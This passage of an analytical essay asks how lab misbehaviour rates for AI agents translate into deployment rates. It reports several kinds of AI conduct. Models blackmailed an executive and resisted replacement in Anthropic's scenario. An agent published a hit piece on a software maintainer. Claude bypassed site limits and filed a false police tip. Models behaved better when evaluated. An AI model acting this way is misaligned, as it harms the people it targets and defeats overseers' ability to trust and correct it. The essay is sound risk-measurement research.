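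Engineers can collect sensor data during a HALT, but as *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) points out, the assessment remains qualitative. Similarly, the 100 runs per model in the blackmail study give a precise failure rate under the test conditions, but they don't make those conditions more typical.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, defended the study as an existence proof, according to Mowshowitz. It was meant to show that in some situations a model will blackmail someone even though nobody has told it to do anything harmful. One such situation was enough to reveal a failure of the training, which Anthropic had meant to work even in unrealistic scenarios. Hubinger also distinguished the result from a jailbreak, in which a user's instructions get a model to break its own rules. This defence of the experiment is sound, but an existence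 proof can't show how often models will blackmail people.

The most serious criticism of the blackmail study is that the same failure might never happen in real use. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and the scenario reads like a thriller, with a guilty secret, a deadline and only one way out. The model may just be writing the scene that seems to come next. A prominent critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, objected that the scenario was too bizarre to match any identifiable real situation. If these criticisms are right, the blackmail could be like the failure in Nelson's example, which occurred only under high stress.

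Hubinger agreed that much of the behaviour probably comes from the model continuing the text as the context suggests, but replied that this is true of everything a language model does. Developers don't want a model that will blackmail people whenever it thinks a situation is fictional. An agent with a working email account could make that mistake in a real office, and its threat would do as much harm as if it had known the situation was real.

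Nostalgebraist then tested the objection by rewriting the scenario. In the new versions, a company switches one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model, and the employees behave more professionally. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, although 10 of those runs contained no affair to exploit. But in about half the runs it tried to undermine the switch, sometimes by spreading news of the affair or inventing technical objections. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's results because the situation was much more realistic.

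The system prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and this instruction mattered a great deal. When nostalgebraist removed it and similar text from one of the new versions, Claude Opus 4 tried to be helpful in all ten runs and showed no concern for its own survival. But removing it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail, as Lynch had also found, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. Ten runs of one version is also a small sample. Still, the experiments suggest that blackmail depends heavily on the details of Anthropic's story, while a broader tendency to resist replacement can appear in a more ordinary setting if the prompt encourages it.

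Hubinger describes the research as an early step in a kind of binary search between highly artificial scenarios in which models misbehave and realistic ones in which they don't. The aim is to find the most realistic scenario that still produces misbehaviour.

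## What would it take to turn a blackmail rate into a deployment rate?

Even a perfectly realistic scenario would only give a conditional failure rate, which is how often the model misbehaves once the situation arises. Lynch and colleagues write that a transcript of misbehaviour matters for real use if a similar set-up could plausibly arise there and the model would act as it did in the test. Rerunning the test can't show how often the situation arises in deployment, but a fault tree can break the situation into simpler conditions, some of which a company might be able to count.

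### A fault tree for blackmail

The top event is an AI agent blackmailing someone during a session, which is one continuous piece of work for a user. One run of a blackmail evaluation simulates one session, so the session is the unit for both the exposure and the test result.

In Anthropic's 2025 scenario, four conditions hold before the model decides what to do. It can read and send email without supervision, it learns of a threat to itself or its goal, it has damaging information about the person responsible, and it has no acceptable alternative. The last condition belongs in the fault tree because the models generally preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had any. The four conditions and the model's decision go under an AND gate. The threat has its own OR gate, because plans to replace a model, plans to restrict its autonomy, and a conflict with its assigned goal could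 each set off harmful behaviour.

The numbers for the four conditions below are invented. The 96% is Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the test.

| Step | Share of sessions that reached this step | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read and send email unsupervised | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| It learns of a threat to itself or its goal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| It holds damaging information about the person responsible | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
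| It has no acceptable alternative | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| It chooses blackmail | 96 in 100 | 0.96 in 1 billion |

If people ran a billion sessions a year, the tree would predict about one blackmail attempt a year.

Each share in the middle column applies only to sessions that have met the conditions above it. An agent that reads a whole company's email is more likely than other agents to come across an executive's affair. If agents learn such secrets only from email, then 1 in 100 of the sessions with email access is 1 in 10,000 of all sessions, and an analyst who put the second figure in the table would underestimate the risk 100-fold. Engineers make a similar mistake when they ignore common-cause failures.

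The last share should be an average over all the real situations that meet the four conditions and all the models in use. The 96% comes from one model in one scenario. If half of these sessions ran on Claude Opus 4 and half on a model that never blackmails, the average would be 48%. The average may already be much lower for some products. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored full marks in its evaluation of such behaviour. If a model never blackmailed in 100 runs, the upper limit on its blackmail rate would still be 3%, or about one attempt in 33 years with the invented exposure.

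### Which errors matter most

Halving the measured blackmail rate halves the estimate, to about one attempt every two years. Errors in the exposure can change the estimate far more. If each of the four shares is ten times too low, the true figure is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 times higher, or about 9,600 attempts a year. If each is ten times too high, it is about one attempt in 10,000 years.

Those are the extremes, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure of each share to within a factor of ten either way. On a logarithmic scale, bell-shaped errors of this kind combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

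√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 powers of ten

The 95% range for the product is therefore a factor of 100 either way, from about one attempt a century to about 100 a year. This assumes that the errors are independent, and the range would be wider if they tended to go in the same direction. For example, someone who underestimates how quickly businesses are giving agents access to their systems will probably set several of the shares too low at once.

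Anthropic's 100 test runs already give Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in the scenario to within several percentage points, and a million more would barely reduce the uncertainty about its blackmail rate in deployment.

The tree is more useful for deciding how to reduce the risk. Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the rate of this kind of blackmail tenfold, whatever the others are. A business that can't tell whether its risk is one in a million or one in a trillion can still lower it by having a person approve the agent's outgoing email.

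### Data on agents' access and supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data relevant to the first condition. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software, and had Claude classify them. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

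That leaves 27% of actions with no apparent human involvement. The true share could be higher, because when staff checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never made the opposite mistake. The true share could also be lower, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe.

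Few of these agents resemble the one in the blackmail scenario. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and fields such as customer service, sales and finance for no more than a few per cent each. But some agents do monitor email and alert operators to urgent business messages, a group of actions with a high autonomy score (7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10).

These percentages can't be used directly in the tree, because they are shares of tool calls and Anthropic has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions. Suppose every session has 20 tool calls. Then 0.8% of calls could mean anything from 0.8% of sessions, if the irreversible actions all fall in sessions that contain nothing else, to 16%, if no session contains more than one. Many irreversible actions aren't emails, and people approve some of them in advance. On the other hand, an agent may be able to send email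 throughout a session without ever doing so. The invented 1 in 100 is plausible for the first condition, but it can't be confirmed from these data.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This works quite well for code, which a programmer can test before releasing it, but it would work less well for email, because the agent may already have sent a threat by the time a supervisor interrupts.

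The study doesn't cover the threat, the damaging information or the lack of alternatives, and its method would be hard to apply to any of them. Anthropic excludes any group of actions that comes from too few tool calls or customers, so a situation that arises in one session in a million would probably be left out. Anthropic also can't reliably distinguish real work from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking groups are evaluations. A researcher who runs a blackmail evaluation through the API produces a session with email access, a planned replacement and an executive's affair, so an analyst who searched the traffic for those conditions could end up counting tests instead of real cases.

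Any such figure would also need frequent updating. The sample covers late 2025 and early 2026, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

### What an absence of reports shows

One could avoid the tree by counting blackmail attempts in real use. When Anthropic published its study in 2025, it knew of none. That is more reassuring if many sessions had taken place and someone was likely to notice an attempt.

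If the chance of an attempt is p in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of no attempts in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, the usual 95% upper bound for tests without a failure. In the field, people may notice only a share d of the attempts. The chance of a noticed attempt is then pd in each session, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

For a billion sessions without a single report, the bound is as follows:

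| Share of attempts that someone would notice and report | Upper bound on attempts in a billion sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

The absence of reports gives no information about d, the probability that an incident is reported, so d has to be estimated from other evidence. For blackmail, d could be low. The threat works because the victim wants to keep something secret, and a victim who gives in has a strong reason not to tell the company why the AI system is still running.

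In the invented tree, only about one session a year would meet all four conditions, and the expected number of attempts is 0.96 a year. Even with perfect reporting, there would be a 38% chance of a year with no attempts, so a clean record would be almost no evidence about what models do in such sessions. Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate in the laboratory is therefore compatible with an empty list of real incidents.

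Incidents can escape notice even when a company searches its own test records for them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing files for METR, which evaluates AI models. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

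The first scan thus caught three of the four known incidents and missed one, even though Anthropic knew what it was looking for and had the transcripts. Researchers looking for blackmail in other companies' offices would have neither advantage. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller set consists of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the larger one includes a lot of material that offered little or no opportunity for a break-in. Neither figure is a deployment rate, because none of this was customer use.

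### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to coerce a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, by a route that isn't in the tree. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, explained that AI tools had caused a surge in poor contributions, so the project now required the involvement of a human who understood any new code (quoted in Daring Fireball, *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). When an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

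The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh analyses the owner's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act on its own. The owner mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to harm anyone. The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack.

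The agent met the tree's first condition in a different form, because it could publish on its own website rather than send email. Shambaugh had blocked its goal but hadn't threatened to replace it. The agent had no secret to use against him, so it researched him and wrote a long post with obvious factual errors. It also had acceptable alternatives, such as offering its code to another project. A tree based only on Anthropic's scenario would have given this event a probability of zero.

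An analyst could add a branch for agents that publish attacks on people who reject their work. The conditions for this branch are probably much more common than a replacement threat combined with an affair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can publish without review in 1 session in 1,000, and that somebody rejects its work in 1 in 10 of those sessions. A model that retaliates after only 1 in 100,000 of these rejections would publish about one attack per billion sessions (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.00001), which is close to the rate for the whole blackmail tree. This model would almost certainly have a failure rate of 0% in a test with 100 runs.

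Shambaugh's case can't supply the missing rate, and it may not even count as one event. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted by itself, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The AI Incident Database entry that includes *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has "allegedly" in its title.

The denominator is even harder to establish. It would be the number of sessions, n, run by comparable agents. But the agent sent its code request, published the attack and posted an apology within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, which could count as one session or as dozens. Its owner also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Even if we knew n, one event would leave a 90% confidence interval for the rate from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n, a difference of more than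 90-fold.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more cases in which an AI system affected the world outside a laboratory. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its webpage-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

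None of these four kinds of behaviour is coercion, so they don't count as blackmail attempts. They do show that models sometimes go beyond what they are allowed to do on real systems, and that the people affected may not find out until much later. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, posing as a person who might have information about the case. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained they were not told for months that the tip came from a model.

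Calculating a failure rate from such cases would require dividing their number by the number of sessions in which Claude could have done the same thing. The result would apply to Anthropic's own tests and internal work, where the exposure can be very different from a customer's. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model that contacted the police had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Few businesses would ask an agent to do that. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic should therefore record fewer of these incidents there even if its models behave exactly as before.

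## Can deployment rates be forecast by sampling realistic use?

The fault tree for blackmail relied on guesses about how often each condition arises. For common kinds of misbehaviour, a developer can avoid most of this guessing by testing a new model on a random sample of real user requests. If the sample resembles future use, each situation appears in it about as often as it will in deployment, so the share of replies that show misbehaviour estimates the deployment rate. The developer doesn't have to list the situations or measure how often each one occurs. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, and in June 2026 it published a comparison of its forecasts with what happened after release.

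### How a deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
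4. Have an AI model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share that fails is the forecast, which the team freezes.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare.

If 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies contained hate speech, for example, the forecast would be 10 per 100,000 replies.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, inventing facts and lying about tool use, but none involved an agent coercing someone to get its way.

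Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were true predictions, since the team worked out the others after the fact. The GPT-5.4 freeze was also slightly less strict than step 4 suggests. The team registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the result, so a mistake in the grading instructions would affect both. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but not that the grader is right.

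### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing stress test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the stress test in 7 (54%), hardly better than chance. Three of the stress test's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so the test showed no change even when the real rate rose 18-fold.

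However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the stress test in 16.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the real rates was 0.91 across 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly reflects those differences will have one. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

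The team had also committed in advance to using the last model's rates as one of its baselines, and the simulation didn't beat them overall. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, didn't beat either the old rates or the stress test by a statistically significant margin.

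These are five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was very useful for predicting lying about tools, which became about three times as common. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, so anyone who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem nearly solved. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

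The simulation does better at discovering new problems, at least in the case of calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search in step 3 would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in this ChatGPT traffic, so the search can be judged on only one example.

### Unrealistic environments and changed usage

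A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / forecast)

The environment error is the real rate divided by the replay rate. It would be 1 in a perfect simulation, because the same model is answering the same kinds of message. The usage error is the replay rate divided by the forecast, and it would be 1 if people talked to GPT-5.4 just as they had talked to GPT-5.2. The two errors can partly cancel out.

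Most of the largest misses came from the simulated environment. Without that error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast (21/2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected. It is fairly encouraging that the environment caused most of these misses, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't observe how people will use a model that isn't out yet.

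Misbehaviour rates still depend on how people use the model. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Sampling only the latest conversations would probably help, but if a new model comes with a new tool, those conversations won't include any examples of people using it.

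Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so the team tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough check. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were worst where usage had changed most, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. They would therefore be least useful to an outside auditor interested in blackmail by agents.

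### Simulating an agent's work

A chatbot's reply usually depends on little besides the conversation, but an agent's next action may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls and on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would be realistic, but it could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI instead has a second AI model make up the result of each tool call. To keep the results plausible, it can look at the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent.

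They then showed an AI judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of the extra help. A perfect simulation would be picked 50% of the time. However, the judge and the tool simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds tuning the two against each other, so a different judge might spot the simulation more often.

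GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. This comparison tests only the environment error, since the model and the work were the same in both. It doesn't show how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour once employees start giving it different work.

Neither sample includes the agents most like the one in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts and API traffic, and the Codex sample consists of programming by OpenAI's staff. A company whose agents handle email could run the same kind of simulation on its own records.

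### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations and a developer simulates 1 million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the behavior appears once in the million sampled conversations, the estimated rate will be one in a million, ten times the true rate of one in ten million. If it doesn't appear, the estimate will be zero. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The invented fault tree for blackmail gave a rate of about one attempt per billion sessions. At that rate, a simulation of a million sessions would have a 0.1% chance of producing one.

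If a model gives a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would happen 100 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour that is almost impossible to observe in testing and compares the problem to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft.

Stress tests find rare failures much faster than sampling realistic use does, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A statistical method called importance sampling can do both if the testers know how much they have skewed their sample.

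### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers deliberately run dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is how often condition x occurs in real use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, a failure under x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated field failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of runs:

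estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose a model gets 2,000 test runs. Half of them use a condition that real users meet once in a million sessions, and the other half are ordinary sessions. The model fails in 300 of the 1,000 dangerous runs and in none of the ordinary ones. (The numbers are invented.)

- The raw failure rate is 300/2,000 = 15%.
- The weight of each failure is 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002.
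- The weighted rate is 300 × 0.000002/2,000 = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million.

The exposure identity gives the same answer, because a one-in-a-million condition with a 30% conditional failure rate contributes 3 failures per 10 million sessions. The skewed sample reduces the number of runs needed, since the testers would otherwise have needed about a billion sessions to see 300 failures.

The weighted rate is only as accurate as p(x), the estimate of how often each condition occurs in use. If p(x) assumes the dangerous condition occurs once in a million sessions, but it occurs once in 100,000, the true rate is ten times higher than the weighted rate.

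The ordinary runs are also a weak point. After 1,000 of them without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use is 0.3%, or 10,000 times the weighted estimate. A single failure among them would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling works well when testers have good reason to think that nearly all failures happen in the conditions they are oversampling. It can also miss failures altogether if some dangerous condition has no chance of appearing in the test, because weighting only adjusts the results of cases that were run.

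### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem with rare failures. Human drivers in the US crash about twice per million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is as safe can take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used importance sampling to shorten this testing.

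Their test car drives among simulated vehicles that behave like human drivers nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car. The researchers know from recorded traffic how likely a human driver would have been to make that move, and they divide this by the probability that the network would choose it. The ratio is the weight they give a resulting crash. If a human would make the move 1 time in 10,000 and the network makes it 1 time in 10, the crash gets a weight of 1/1,000. When a test contains several such moments, the researchers multiply the ratios.

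In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 of every 310 tests in skewed traffic and about 1 of every 6.3 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching estimates of the crash rate and of how common the different types and severities of crash were. Reaching a set level of precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in skewed traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. This ratio compares numbers of tests and is not an acceleration factor. On two physical tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic, the evaluation took only 156 and 117 tests.

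Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a similar weighted test and a set of fixed scenarios on the same open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe. Here are some of the results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | crash in 79% of cases |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | crash in 71% of cases |
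| Another car cuts in | no crashes |
| Weighted test in simulated city traffic | 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles |

The 71%, like the 96% blackmail rate, is a conditional failure rate. The per-mile figure is about 1,000 times the human crash rate, which nobody could have calculated from the percentages alone. Liu and colleagues also chose more high-risk than low-risk cases for the fixed scenarios.

Researchers can calculate the weights because traffic is well recorded. Liu and colleagues measured the distance and relative speed in 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset. Crashes are too rare in such data, so *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes adjusting how often the simulated drivers make various errors until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles,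 compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulation was adjusted to fit crash statistics. Even so, language-model researchers have nothing comparable for the situations that agents meet.

### Rare replies to a known prompt

Importance sampling is easier to apply to a language model's output than to its input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, then collect replies from the copy. They weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the unsafe copy would. They can calculate both probabilities exactly from the models, so they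 don't have to guess the exposure.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain repetition. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers have so far tried it only on single replies from fairly small models that don't write out their reasoning first.

Such estimates matter because repeating a request can produce harmful answers that a single attempt misses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

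But a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without any attempt at trickery. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while the worst rewording had a 19% chance. An estimate of the deployment rate would therefore need to reflect how often people use each wording, not just how often they raise the subject.

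### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest tends to grow with the number of prompts, because a larger collection is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt.

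Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests how fast it will grow. Engineers have long used the theory for problems such as floods. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest probabilities follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's three standard forms. If we write the highest probability as 10⁻ᵏ, this means that k shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Here is an invented example in which k shrinks by a quarter:

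| Number of prompts | k | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |

In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test, so one unusual prompt can distort the forecast.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is usually a worse error than being too high when a forecast is meant to warn of danger.

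Another of their experiments is closer to coercion. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead the model to choose such an answer were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method.

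Choosing a self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from blackmailing an executive. The researchers partly acknowledge this, warning that such answers may not reflect more open-ended behaviour. They also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Extreme-value theory needs a sample of real use to forecast what will happen over a larger amount of real use, so it can't make that forecast from a set of invented dramatic scenarios.

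### Why blackmail rates can't be reweighted

Researchers can't weight the failures in a blackmail evaluation because nobody knows p(x), the share of real sessions that resemble the scenario. Road researchers can count thousands of recorded cut-ins, but there is no collection of real sessions in which an agent learned that it was about to be replaced and also knew a secret about the person responsible. Companies keep their agents' records private, and no single developer sees them all.

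It isn't even clear what x should be. The exact emails in Anthropic's scenario will never occur in a real office, so their p(x) is practically zero. Researchers would have to define a broader class, such as "the agent learns of a threat and has a way to pressure someone". A broader class is easier to count, but one scenario's failure rate is less likely to apply to all of it. Blackmail became much rarer when nostalgebraist rewrote the story with more professional employees, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording one sentence can change a failure rate more than 100,000-fold.

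Researchers can calculate how often a behaviour occurs over a distribution of prompts they invent, but this doesn't establish how often it occurs in deployment. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by a random procedure whose probabilities they know exactly. They then estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers by multiplying probabilities across a series of stages. If 1 prompt in 10 gets a fairly long answer, and 1 in 10 of those gets a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is 1 in 100. With more stages, they can estimate the rates of much rarer events. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common the behaviour is in deployment.

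The test frequencies, q(x), are also a problem. In a study with one blackmail scenario, q(x) is 1 for that scenario and 0 for every other situation, so even correctly weighted results would leave out cases like the attack on the matplotlib maintainer.

Finally, reweighting corrects only for how often a condition occurs. It assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use under that condition. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the evaluations.

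A developer could get usable weights by starting from real sessions instead of an invented story, because it could then count how often a risky situation arises rather than guess. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a company searched 10 million real agent sessions and found 1,000 in which the agent read that it would be replaced. It could replay all 1,000 with a new model and simulated tools. If the model threatened someone in two of them, this kind of session would account for an estimated 2 sessions with threats per 10 million sessions overall. The estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 7 per 10 million, and it would leave out threats in other kinds of session.

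## What happens when designers build to the test?

The estimates so far treat the product as fixed, but designers see test results and change the product, often with the next test in mind. This can make a good result less informative even if the product has nothing like the engine software that some carmakers used to detect emissions tests and cheat on them.

### The other side of the car

Carmakers responded quickly when IIHS introduced the small-overlap test in 2012. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

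IIHS had crash-tested only the driver's side. In 2016 its engineers ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, hitting the right front corner at 40 mph.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Intrusion into the cabin, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | slightly more |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | almost the same |
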